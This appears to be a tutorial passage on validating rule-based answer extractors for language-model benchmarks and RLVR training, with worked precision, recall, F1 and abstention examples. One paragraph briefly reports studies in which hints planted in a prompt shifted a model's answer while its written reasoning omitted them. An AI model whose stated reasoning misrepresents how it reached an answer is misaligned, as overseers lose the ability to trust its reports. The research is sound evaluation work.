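# Validating rule-based answer extractors with precision, recall and F1

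## How an answer extractor turns model text into a score

A rule-based answer extractor is a program that finds the final answer in a language model's response so that a grading program can score it. The response may also include working, corrections, units and caveats around the number or letter that answers the question. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and a benchmark of a thousand questions produces more text than most teams will read. The extractor searches each response for fixed patterns, usually written as regular expressions (a notation for describing strings of characters, such as "the word Answer, a colon, then digits"), and returns whatever matches.

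A bad extraction pattern changes a model's score even when the model stays the same. Auditors therefore compare the extractor's results with those of careful readers and report precision, the share of returned answers that are right, and recall, the share of answers in the text that the extractor recovers. Interpreting either figure requires knowing how the extractor processes an output and where it can go wrong.

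### The steps from text to verdict

Some teams use a second language model to read the output, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes hand-written rules as the dominant choice in recent work on mathematical reasoning. For *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026) built a typical pipeline to test three small models on school and university mathematics. They prompt each model to put its final answer after a set marker, and the program takes the text after that marker as the candidate answer. If the marker is missing, fallback rules search for boxed expressions in LaTeX (the typesetting language of mathematics), numbers, symbolic expressions and concluding phrases.

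The program then normalises the candidate by rewriting the string in a standard form. It removes stray spaces, punctuation and LaTeX commands, and handles units, fractions, decimals and percentages. Next it compares the result with the reference answer, which is the correct answer in the benchmark's key. The comparison rules depend on the type of answer and allow a small numerical tolerance where appropriate. The program then returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. The whole program, from extraction to verdict, is the checker, which many papers call a verifier.

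### Common rules and their order

Most extractors draw on the same few patterns. They take the contents of the last `\boxed{}` (the LaTeX command that frames an expression), the words after "the answer is", or the rest of a line that begins with "Answer:". If none of these patterns matches, they take the last number in the output. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes anchored rules, which require a phrase such as "Final answer is", from unanchored ones, which accept a number or expression anywhere. It acknowledges that an unanchored rule can return a number the model never meant as its answer. A manual check of every item found no such error in that study's outputs, but this is little evidence about a model that writes differently.

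Strict rules miss answers and loose rules misread them, so programmers usually chain the two and try the strict ones first. For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the extractor in Qian and He's *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks first for a number after four hash signs (the benchmark's own convention, which their prompt requests), then for a boxed number, then for "the answer is", and finally for the last number. Qian and He counted how often each rule fired over 84,416 outputs per model. The hash-sign rule matched 99.9 per cent of outputs from Tülu-3-8B-RLVR but only 1.6 per cent from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was given the same instruction. The last-number rule was used for 76.3 per cent of the Llama outputs, so the same extractor scored the two models largely by different rules. The checker marked as correct 76.5 per cent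 of the Llama answers extracted by the last-number rule, against 83.4 per cent of those extracted by "the answer is". These rates don't show whether misreadings or worse answers explain the difference; someone would have to read the outputs to find out.

A checker can also work without fallbacks. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Qian and He accept only a boxed answer, so the 27.7 per cent of Llama's outputs without one scored zero, even if the answer they reached was correct.

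Multiple-choice questions need their own chain of rules. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) describes the one used with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. It searches for "answer is (X)", then for "Answer: X", then for the last standalone capital letter from A to J. If all three searches fail, it picks an option at random. The third rule can mistake the English pronoun "I" for an answer, so a closing remark like "I am fairly sure" can be read as a choice of option I.

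Searching for an anchor word does not stop an extractor from picking the wrong number either. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) prints the function that a widely used Kaggle notebook applies to MGSM, a translation of 250 GSM8K problems into ten languages. The function discards everything up to the last occurrence of "Answer" (or its equivalent in the language of the question), deletes all commas, and returns the last remaining number. Given "Answer: 12 apples, at 3 dollars each", it returns 3 rather than 12. To fix other faults in this function, Peter and colleagues dropped the anchor and took the last number anywhere in the response. This worked better on their data, though they concede that it is easy to construct cases where it picks the wrong value.

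### Four outputs to one question

Suppose a tank holds 3 litres of water, Ana draws off 1.75 litres in the morning and 0.75 litres in the evening, and a model is asked how many litres remain. The reference answer is 0.5. The extractor has two rules. It returns the number or fraction that follows "the answer is", and if that phrase is absent, it returns the last number in the output. The comparison is crude and requires the extracted string to match the reference answer character by character.

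| Output | Extractor returns | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana takes 2.5 litres, and 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The answer is 0.5." | 0.5 | correct | The program reads the answer correctly |
| "Half a litre remains." | nothing | incorrect | No rule covers a number in words |
| "Ana takes 2.5 litres in all, so half a litre remains." | 2.5 | incorrect | The last-number rule picks up an intermediate result |
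| "The answer is 1/2." | 1/2 | incorrect | The extractor finds the right string, and the comparison with "0.5" fails |

All four outputs are right, but the checker marks only one as correct. "Half a litre remains" and the longer sentence about 2.5 litres both fail because of an extraction error, meaning the extractor does not return the answer that a careful reader finds. In the logs, the first error appears as an abstention, which a programmer can count, but the second appears as a plausible number with no sign of an error.

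"The answer is 1/2" fails because of a comparison error. The extractor finds the right answer, but the comparison code doesn't recognise one half written in two notations. Real checkers fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reproduces a probability problem with the reference answer 448/15625, for which a rule-based checker rejected the equivalent decimal, 0.028672, in the model's boxed answer. *TinyV* (2025) lists rejections caused by a missing space in "f(x)=2x" and by a plus sign in front of an infinity symbol. Units also cause trouble. Huang and colleagues give the examples of "3 hours" against "180 minutes" and 0.5π against 90°. The second pair matches only if the program can determine that the question is about an angle.

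Parsing errors can affect the reference answer as well as the model's. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker built on Math-Verify, an open-source tool that parses and compares mathematical expressions. According to the report, the reference answer had to be wrapped in a box before parsing, because parsing it without one could alter the expression.

The boundary between extraction and comparison depends partly on how the code divides the work, but it is useful to draw it at the value the extractor returns. French writers often use a dot where English writers use a comma in large numbers, so "2.000" means two thousand. The Kaggle function treats the dot as a decimal point, strips the zeros after it, and returns 2. This counts as an extraction error because the function found the right characters but returned a different number from the one written. If the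 extractor had returned "2.000" unchanged and a later step had converted it to 2, it would be a comparison error. The distinction matters for repair, because a better search pattern won't fix the comparison of "1/2", and a better equivalence test can't recover the right answer once the extractor has returned 2.5.

Programs also differ in how they treat an abstention. Powers and colleagues count it as incorrect. MMLU-Pro chooses an option at random, which gives a one-in-ten chance of credit on a ten-option question. *GEMS* (2026), a study with 50 GSM8K problems, separates rejected outputs into extraction bugs, truncated responses and genuine errors, and restores credit for the bugs. It has no category for outputs that the script credited by mistake, so its corrections can only raise a score.

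A low abstention rate does not show that an extractor reads answers correctly. Powers and colleagues sort responses into correct answers, wrong answers, extraction failures (abstentions) and hard failures, where the model returned nothing because of a crash or a timeout. They classed 97.4 per cent of Phi3:3.8b's responses to the Grade 8 questions as wrong answers and 0.16 per cent as extraction failures. They correctly infer that unparsed output did not cause the low score. But the "wrong answer" category holds every parsed answer that fails to match, so it would include a misread intermediate number like Ana's 2.5 as well as the model's real mistakes. It would also include a correct answer in a format that the normalising rules do not cover, a risk that Powers and colleagues concede, and they did not read the transcripts. They also warn that a mismatch between their prompt and the chat format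 the model expects might have produced fluent, parseable and incorrect responses.

### Two ground truths

An audit of the extractor needs two standards, the reference answer and the stated answer. The stated answer is the final answer that a careful reader finds in the model's output. Extraction is faithful when it returns the stated answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model leaves out the evening in Ana's problem and writes "The answer is 1.25." An extractor that returns 1.25 is faithful, and the verdict "incorrect" is also right because the model made the error.

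A checker's reading of an answer and its verdict are judged by different standards, so one can be right when the other is wrong. When the correct answer is 0.5 litres, a model might write "3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which I round up to one litre." Its stated answer, one litre, is wrong, but the last-number rule skips the word "one" and returns 0.5, so the model gets credit. If the model instead writes "Ana takes 2.5 litres, so two litres remain," the extractor returns 2.5 and the checker rejects it. That verdict is right because two litres is also wrong, so an audit that looks only at verdicts would miss the extractor's error.

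*LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, tested extraction separately from correctness. For each of 100 outputs, both correct and incorrect, an evaluator received the task, the raw response and the extracted answer, and judged only whether the extraction matched the response. A human then reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed one clear extraction error, where the extractor missed that the tested model had revised its answer midway. The extractor was a language model, but the method also works for rule-based extractors.

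Some measurements don't need a reference answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran a model ten times on each prompt to measure how consistent its answers were. They counted two runs as agreeing when the extracted answers matched, and excluded any run from which their rules could not extract an answer. They only needed the extraction to be faithful, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent.

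The word "faithful" has another, better-known use in research on language models, which Levy and colleagues also discuss. Chain-of-thought faithfulness concerns whether the reasoning a model writes down reflects the computation that led to its answer. For example, experimenters have planted hints in a prompt and found that the answer shifted towards the hint while the written reasoning never mentioned it. An extractor doesn't affect this kind of faithfulness. If such a model ends with "The answer is B", faithful extraction returns B, even if all the reasoning above it is a rationalisation.

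### What the verdicts are for

Benchmark scoring is the older use of a verdict. A team runs a model on every question, counts the outputs that the checker marks correct, and publishes the share as the model's accuracy. Developers use these figures to compare models and, according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), to decide on funding and whether to release a model. The same article describes a benchmark that marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong because the key had "$5". A parsing rule also caused much of the gap between GPT-5's scores on the French and English parts of MGSM, which were 80.0 and 97.6 per cent. Peter and colleagues recovered about ten of the missing points by changing the number format in the regular expression, and corrected translations and questions accounted for most of the rest. A reader who saw only the original scores could easily have concluded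 that GPT-5 reasons worse in French.

Verdicts also serve as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own outputs instead of copying worked solutions. The model, called the policy, writes several outputs for the same question, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker produces that number by comparing the output with a known answer, typically giving 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The checkers are much the same as in benchmarking. *Omni-R1* (2026) uses one that finds a "Final Answer:" marker, normalises the text after it, and tries a numerical comparison, then a symbolic one, then plain text. A component in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library takes the prediction from between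 two answer tags and the reference from the boxed expression in the benchmark's solution. If the policy writes eight solutions to Ana's problem and the checker marks three correct, the update makes outputs like those three more probable, including any habits of phrasing they share. A correct "1/2" among the other five counts as a failure.

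## Computing precision, recall and F1 for an extractor

Someone has to read the outputs and count how often a checker discards a correct "1/2". Precision and recall, the ratios that summarise such counts, come from information extraction, the older field of pulling facts out of text by program. *FASTUS*, a description of one such system, gives the example of a text with 100 possible answers, where the system gives 80 answers and 60 of them are right. Recall is 60 per cent (60 of the 100 possible answers), and precision is 75 per cent (60 of the 80 answers given).

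An auditor of an answer extractor counts how often the program returned the stated answer (the extraction level) and how often the checker was right to mark the output correct or incorrect (the verdict level).

### Counting extracted answers

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs on a benchmark and careful readers read all of them. (Real audits usually read a sample, so their figures have a margin of error.) The readers find a stated answer in 950 outputs, while the other 50 break off or ramble without reaching one. The extractor returns an answer for 800 outputs and abstains on the other 200.

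| | Returns the stated answer | Returns something else | Abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output states an answer | 760 | 30 | 160 | 950 |
| Output states no answer | – | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 760 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of returned answers that are right, 760/800 = 0.95. Recall is the share of stated answers that the extractor recovers, 760/950 = 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which here is 0.87. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, so an extractor needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

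Coverage is the share of outputs for which the extractor returns an answer, right or wrong. Here it is 800/1,000 = 0.80, which equals recall only by coincidence. An extractor that returned a random number from every output would have a coverage of 1 and very low recall.

The 30 misread outputs lower both precision and recall. For example, the extractor returned 2.5 from the sentence about Ana's tank that ends "so half a litre remains". The 2.5 is a wrong answer among the 800 returned, which lowers precision, and the half litre is one of the 950 stated answers that the extractor failed to recover, which lowers recall. If the extractor had abstained on all 30, recall would still be 0.80, but precision would rise to 760/770, or 0.99. The 10 answers returned from outputs that state none lower only precision, and the 160 missed answers lower only recall.

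This double counting can mislead a programmer who uses a standard two-by-two table. The 40 false positives (30 + 10), 190 false negatives (30 + 160), 760 right answers and 40 right abstentions add up to 1,030, because each of the 30 misread outputs is counted twice. Code that puts each output in only one cell and counts the 30 as false positives will report a recall of 760/920, or 0.83, which is too high.

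The Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations of information-extraction systems, counted wrong answers twice in this way. *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources for Robust Semantic Parsing* gives the conferences' formulas, which include a separate rate for each kind of error. For the 1,000 outputs, undergeneration (missed answers over possible ones) is 160/950, or 16.8 per cent. Substitution (wrong answers over all answers returned where one was stated) is 30/790, or 3.8 per cent. Overgeneration (answers returned where there was none, over all answers returned) is 10/800, or 1.25 per cent. These rates show that the extractor's main fault is returning no answer when there is one, which can't be determined from its F1 of 0.87 alone.

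Double counting can account for many of a real system's errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) reports 485 false negatives over 199 clinical cases. In 103 of these false negatives, the system found the right item but gave it a value that did not match the label. Such mismatches also produce false positives, even when the extracted content is clinically correct.

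Misreadings are also hard to spot. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models for numerical ratings and extracted them with a rule that took the last number in each response. One model, grok-4.3, sometimes answered first and explained afterwards, so in 25 of 2,400 trials the rule recorded a number from the explanation, such as an endpoint of the scale. Fourteen of these numbers fell within the permitted range of ±50, so a range check could not catch them. The researchers found the errors by running a second extraction over the stored responses. But they had not stored the responses that yielded no usable value, so an auditor can measure the rule's precision but not its recall.

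### Counting verdicts

The readers compare each stated answer with the reference answer and find that 600 of the 1,000 outputs are correct. We assume that the comparison code is perfect, so every wrong verdict comes from the extraction step.

| | Checker credits | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Truly incorrect | 5 | 395 | 400 |
| Total | 485 | 515 | 1,000 |

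Precision is the share of outputs the checker credits that are truly correct, 480/485 = 0.99. Recall is the share of truly correct outputs that the checker credits, 480/600 = 0.80. F1 is 0.88.

The table also gives the false-positive rate, which neither precision nor recall measures. It is the share of truly incorrect outputs that the checker credits, 5/400 = 0.0125. Subtracting it from recall gives Youden's index, J = 0.80 − 0.0125 = 0.79. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that credits correct and incorrect outputs equally often. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend J for choosing a judge, their word for any classifier that labels model outputs, because the measured difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by J, as long as the judge has the same error rates on both. They suggest reporting it as balanced accuracy, (J +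 1)/2, which is 0.89 here and ranks judges in the same order.

Precision is higher for verdicts (0.99) than for extraction (0.95), although the same program produced both. The extractor returned 40 wrong strings, but only 5 matched the reference answer, and the checker rejected the other 35. Verdict-level precision therefore overstates the extractor's precision, at least when answers are numbers and chance matches are rare. When each question has four options, a misread letter is much more likely to match the reference answer.

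Recall is 0.80 at both levels for a different reason. The extractor misses 120 of the 600 correct answers and 70 of the 350 incorrect ones, a fifth of each. These shares need not be equal, and the treatment of abstentions depends heavily on whether they are.

### The same checker on a weaker model

Recall is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, so it depends on both rates and on how many of the outputs are correct to begin with. If x is the share of all outputs that are correct, R is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then precision = Rx / (Rx + f(1 − x)).

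Suppose the same checker, with the same recall and false-positive rate, grades a model that gets only 10 per cent of the questions right. Out of 1,000 outputs, it marks as correct 80 of the 100 correct ones and about 11 of the 900 incorrect ones. Precision falls to 0.88 even though the checker has not changed.

| Truly correct outputs | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Share of rejected outputs that were correct |
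|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.0125 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 79% |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.0125 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.0125 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2% |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.0125 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.2% |

*HALLMARK* (2026) shows how far precision can fall in a related task, detecting fabricated references in scientific papers. When 2 per cent of references are fabricated, GPT-5.1 reaches a precision of only 4.0 per cent, so about 24 of every 25 references it flags are genuine. As *HALLMARK* points out, how far precision falls depends on the ratio of the detection rate (recall) to the false-positive rate. A precision of 4 per cent at that base rate implies a ratio of about 2. The checker in the example has a ratio of 64 (0.80/0.0125), so its precision stays high until correct outputs become very rare.

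An auditor who reports precision should also report the share of correct outputs in the audit set. The auditor can't assume that a precision of 0.99 measured on a strong model's outputs will hold for a weak model, even if the weak model writes its answers in exactly the same way.

### What F1 leaves out

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. At verdict level that is 960/1,085. The formula does not include the true negatives, which here are the 395 incorrect outputs that the checker rightly rejected. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out that the number of true negatives can change arbitrarily without changing F1.

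As an extreme case, suppose the audit set excluded the 395 rightly rejected outputs, leaving 605. Precision, recall and F1 would not change, because the checker would still credit 480 correct outputs, miss 120 and credit 5 incorrect ones. But those 5 would now be the only incorrect outputs, so the false-positive rate would be 1 and J would be −0.20, which is worse than guessing.

Leaving out true negatives makes sense in fields where correct rejections don't need credit. *F* (2020), a paper on a more interpretable form of the measure, gives the example of document search, where the true negatives are the irrelevant documents that a search engine did not retrieve. A checker's correct rejections should count, because telling wrong answers from right ones is half of its job.

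F1 also doesn't show whether false positives or false negatives are more common. A second checker might credit 570 of the 600 correct outputs and 120 of the 400 incorrect ones. Its precision would be 0.83 and its recall 0.95, giving an F1 of 0.88, the same as the original checker's. But for a model whose true accuracy is 60 per cent, the second checker would report 69 per cent, while the original reports 48.5 per cent. The second checker's J would also be lower, at 0.65 compared with the original's 0.79.

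Auditors can weight precision and recall differently with a weighted version of F1, (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where a β above 1 favours recall. *FASTUS* describes the effect of β the other way round, so the formula behind any published figure is worth checking. The choice of β reflects whether false positives or false negatives matter more, but the formula still leaves out true negatives.

The choice of measure can change which judge is chosen, as Collot and colleagues showed by comparing two judges on 1,000 labelled items, of which 8.3 per cent were safety violations. Judge A had a recall of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.15, and Judge B had 0.57 and 0.08. Judge B scored higher on F1 and accuracy, but Judge A scored higher on Youden's J, by 0.61 to 0.49. Collot and colleagues call A the right choice, and it probably is for comparing models. Someone who had to act on every flagged item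 might still prefer B, because its precision was 0.41 against A's 0.32.

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked models best in 75.2 per cent of them, compared with 61.7 per cent for F1. The simulated false-positive rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so many of these judges were far worse than a typical answer checker. Balanced accuracy's advantage may be smaller among programs that rarely accept a wrong answer.

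Precision is the easiest of these figures to raise. An extractor that returns an answer only when the last line of the output is a single boxed number might return 100 answers from the 1,000 outputs and get all of them right. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.11 and its F1 is 0.19. One of the judges in the Collot paper similarly had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.20. It still had higher accuracy than the judge it was compared with, because only a fifth of the items were positive.

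### Recall loss and the make-up of the rejections

The checker rejected 120 of the 600 correct outputs, a recall loss of 20 per cent. It rejected 515 outputs in total, so 23 per cent of its rejections were mistaken. Authors often use "false-negative rate" for either figure, and here the two are close enough to be mistaken for each other.

Recall loss is 20 per cent in every row of the table above, but the share of rejections that were mistaken ranges from 0.2 per cent for the weakest model to 79 per cent for the strongest. A strong model makes few real errors, so most of the answers the checker rejects are correct.

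*TinyV* contains an example of this confusion. Its researchers had two language models re-judge 226,000 outputs that a rule-based checker had marked incorrect, and found that 87,000, or 38.5 per cent, were correct. That percentage is a share of the rejected outputs, but the abstract reports it as "over 38% of model-generated responses". The researchers describe generating four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, which would make 87,000 less than 9 per cent of the total. Recall loss is a different figure and cannot be calculated from the rejected outputs alone, because its denominator also includes the correct outputs that the checker accepted.

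### The F1 that scores answers

Question answering researchers also use a different F1, unrelated to auditing an extractor, to score one answer against one reference by the words they share. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) convert both texts to lower case, remove punctuation, and treat each as a set of words. They define precision as the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall as the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 as the harmonic mean of the two.

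This token-overlap F1 gives partial credit for wrong answers. If the reference is "June 16, 1911" and the model writes "June 16, 1909", two of three words match and the score is 0.67. Wan and colleagues also report a score of 1.00 for an answer that named a different algebraic group from the reference but used the same symbols. Correct answers can score zero, as "Second" did against "2" and "56,000" did against "56000", although removing the comma, as their definition requires, should have made the two numbers identical.

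An extractor F1 of 0.87 summarises how well a program recovered stated answers over a whole audit set. A mean token-overlap F1 of 0.87 means that a model's answers shared most of their words with the references, but it doesn't measure whether an extractor recovered those answers correctly. When a paper reports "F1" for a question-answering system, the term almost always refers to token-overlap F1.

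### What to do when the extractor returns nothing

The extractor abstained on 200 of the 1,000 outputs. Counting abstentions as wrong gives a measured accuracy of 485/1,000, or 48.5 per cent, while excluding them gives 485/800, or 60.6 per cent. Excluding them brings the result close to the true accuracy of 60 per cent here only because the extractor abstained on correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, which leaves the remaining 800 outputs close to a fair sample.

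The agreement disappears if the extractor skips correct and incorrect answers at different rates. If it skips 40 more of the correct answers and 40 fewer of the incorrect ones, perhaps because correct answers to hard questions tend to be long expressions, measured accuracy after dropping the skipped answers falls to 445/800, or 55.6 per cent. If the differences are reversed, because the model writes rambling responses to questions it cannot answer, the figure rises to 65.6 per cent. In both cases the extractor still returns 800 answers, 760 of them extracted correctly, so its precision and recall are unchanged and an audit of extraction alone could not distinguish the cases.

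In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) counts every abstention as wrong, because otherwise an extractor could inflate the score by abstaining on difficult questions. If abstentions were dropped for the extractor that reads 100 easy outputs, the score would be the model's accuracy on those 100 alone. Lyu also found signs that extraction failures can depend on whether the answer is correct. Language models independently re-read a sample of the responses, and in about a tenth of the whole sample they found an answer where the extractor had found none. Those answers were more often correct for models trained by reinforcement learning than for their base models.

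*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) allows one retry, then follows the same rule. Its benchmark has two possible answers, one of which is "Unknown", and an unreadable output never counts as "Unknown". If it did, garbled text would have received credit on half of the synthetic questions.

Counting abstentions as wrong also has a drawback: it mixes the ability to answer with the ability to follow a format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, adopts the rule as the conservative choice and tests its effect. Of 38,377 documents, gpt-oss-20b gave an unreadable reply on 9 and Mistral 7B on 2,771. Removing the documents with unreadable replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points on each of three prompts. The prompts stayed in the same order, so the conclusion about them still held, but a comparison between the two models would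 have to allow for those three points.

Dropping abstentions has little effect on the results when there are very few of them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes unreadable responses, but it obtained a valid score for 101,977 of 102,048 responses, using a language model first and regular expressions as a fallback. Even if all 71 excluded responses had been correct, the overall accuracy would barely have changed. Levy and colleagues, who measured how consistently a model repeats its answer, use a looser rule. They keep a question if at least 5 of its 10 runs yield an answer, so up to half of a question's runs can be missing.

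*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 responses and a 98.7 per cent success rate for its parser. It excludes the failures from accuracy because it attributes them to contradictory answers, extreme length and endless repetition, which it calls "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations". But that is a reason to include them, since a model's failure to give a usable answer belongs in its score. The case for exclusion is strongest when the parser is at fault.

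A single paper can use both rules. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts unreadable responses as incorrect when it reports accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but excludes them from the denominator for questions where the researchers removed the correct option. Those questions also let the model reply "ABSTAIN", which is a valid answer and must be kept separate from the parser's own abstentions.

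The safest course is to publish enough detail for readers to apply either rule. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tests whether two model-written formalisations of a text agree, and reports the 54 agreements both as 56.2 per cent of the 96 attempts and as 59.3 per cent of the 91 that could be evaluated. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) excludes invalid outputs from its main figures but also reports the result with each one counted as a failure, because they may not be missing at random.

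*AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages sway a model's yes-or-no judgements, tests that worry. Of 84,088 responses, 7.09 per cent yielded no label, and the rate differed between experimental conditions by more than chance would explain. Two models produced most of the failures. When the author excluded one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, the main effect stayed the same to two decimal places. The author then filled in every missing label in whichever direction would most distort the result, but noted that neither extreme is plausible.

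The same exercise on the 1,000 outputs gives an accuracy of 48.5 per cent if all 200 abstentions are wrong and 68.5 per cent if all are right. The true 60 per cent lies inside that range, but the range is 20 points wide and assumes that the verdicts on the 800 returned answers are correct. For this reason, a report should give coverage alongside any accuracy figure. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) excludes invalid outputs from its results and notes that a high score among the valid ones does not establish that a model reliably produces an answer anyone can evaluate.

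## Making the ground truth for an audit

The 1,000 outputs in the worked example were already labeled. In a real audit, someone has to label the outputs, and any labeling errors carry over into the precision and recall. People can read a sample of real outputs and record what each one states. Alternatively, an auditor can rewrite answers known to be right, so that the correct verdict follows from how each test case was built.

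### What annotators see

At the extraction level, annotators need only the question and the output. They should write down the stated answer before they see the reference answer or the extractor's result. Suppose the output is "3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which I round up to one litre" and the extractor returns 0.5. An annotator who knows that the reference answer is 0.5 may well record 0.5 instead of one litre, and the audit will then count the extractor's misreading as correct. A program can later compare the annotator's answer with the extractor's, leaving a person to settle the pairs that differ only in notation.

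At the verdict level, annotators do need the reference answer. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report of a multilingual language model, describes a check in which a person read the question, the generated answer and the ground truth for 1,200 outputs from three models, and marked whether each answer matched. The researchers then correlated these marks with the verdicts of a regular-expression parser and of a language model. A correlation coefficient measures how strongly two sets of verdicts are related, but it doesn't distinguish correct answers the parser missed from wrong answers it credited. A two-by-two table of the parser's verdicts against the same 1,200 labels would count each kind of error.

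Annotators at this level also need a way to mark the reference answer as wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the checkers used for training, cites a study that built deliberately noisy labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong. Of those answers, 16.4 per cent were correct but had been rejected because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence test had failed.

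The check in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* comes closer to an extraction audit. Its first author reviewed 1,280 items and recorded whether the pipeline had captured the model's answer, regardless of whether that answer matched the key. The author disagreed with the pipeline on 17 items, for 98.7 per cent agreement, but could see both the extracted answer and the key while reviewing. Apart from 100 randomly chosen free-text answers, the sample also contained only items that the pipeline had scored as incorrect or could not read. Such a check can find correct answers that the pipeline missed, but it will almost never find wrong answers that the pipeline scored as correct.

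The check in *LogicSkills*, the formal-logic benchmark, separated extraction from correctness more clearly because its evaluator had no answer key. The evaluator flagged five of the 100 extractions, and the human reviewer confirmed only one as a clear failure. In another, the extractor had correctly copied a malformed formula without repairing it. In the other three, the response contradicted itself, and the reviewer judged the extraction reasonable. On this basis, *LogicSkills* reports an extraction accuracy of 98 to 99 per cent. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of regular expressions, since the extractor was GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also the evaluator, so it was checking its own extractions.

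### Ambiguous outputs and revised answers

Careful readers will disagree about some outputs unless they have written rules. If a model writes, "The answer is 1.25. No, I left out the evening, so the answer is 0.5," the sensible convention is to treat the last answer it commits to, 0.5, as the stated answer. An extractor that stops at the first match for "the answer is" returns 1.25, and the audit should count that as an error. If an output gives two incompatible answers without indicating which one stands, annotators can record that it has no single stated answer and group it with the 50 outputs in the worked example that reach no answer.

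The instructions that the API study gave its language-model extractor would work equally well for human annotators. Under them, a model has chosen an option if it gives the letter or paraphrases the option's text. It has not chosen one if it refuses, asks the user for clarification or ranks several options, and letters that appear only in an explanation of why other options are wrong don't count. For questions about who is in the wrong in a personal dispute, the study's program instead takes whichever of the two possible verdicts appears first in the first 150 characters of the response. This suits responses that open with a judgement and then discuss it, but it would misread responses that later reverse it.

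Annotators will still be unsure about some outputs. The guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of language models as graders, let annotators mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" for the researchers to review. They also set rules for recurring cases. If the reference is "December 20", then "December" is incorrect, but "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the extra detail isn't wrong. An auditor who records the doubtful outputs separately can report the results both with those outputs counted as correct and with them counted as incorrect.

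### Agreement between annotators and held-out outputs

When two people label the same outputs, their disagreements show how much the labels depend on the reader. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how much prompt wording affects scores, used three students who did not know the research topic. They all labelled the same outputs, producing 10,800 labels in total, and a majority vote settled the few disagreements.

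Researchers usually report agreement on two-way labels as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of outputs on which two annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. The correction matters when nearly all the labels are the same. Two annotators who each mark 95 of 100 extractions as faithful, and who agree on 96 of the 100, have a kappa of only 0.58, because chance would produce 90.5 per cent agreement. When annotators transcribe answers instead of choosing between two labels, chance agreement on a number is close to zero and the raw percentage is enough.

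Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) describe one of the more careful tests of a regular-expression checker in *Around the World in 24 Hours*. They asked eight chat models questions about time zones and wrote patterns to extract the time and date from free-form replies. Two annotators labelled 3,600 replies as correct or incorrect against the target answer, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 across the models. Apart from random slips, most disagreements came from a question that asked only for the time given in the prompt. Some models converted it to UTC, which isn't exactly wrong, but the guidelines required the local time. An expert decided the disputed cases.

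Holtermann and colleagues then split the labelled replies in half, using one half to write and tune the patterns and the other to test them. Rules written while reading a set of outputs tend to fit the phrasings in that set, so a score on the same outputs would overstate how well the rules work on new ones. On the test half, the checker agreed with the human labels at least 98 per cent of the time for every model. Precision ranged from 94.7 to 100 per cent and recall from 96.7 to 100 per cent.

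Once a programmer reads the errors in the test half and changes the rules to fix them, that half becomes development data, and the next test needs fresh labels. Both halves in this study also came from the same eight models and the same question templates, so the results are weak evidence of how the rules would perform on a ninth model that phrases its answers differently. Keeping all of one model's outputs out of the rule-writing half would test this.

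### Choosing which outputs to label

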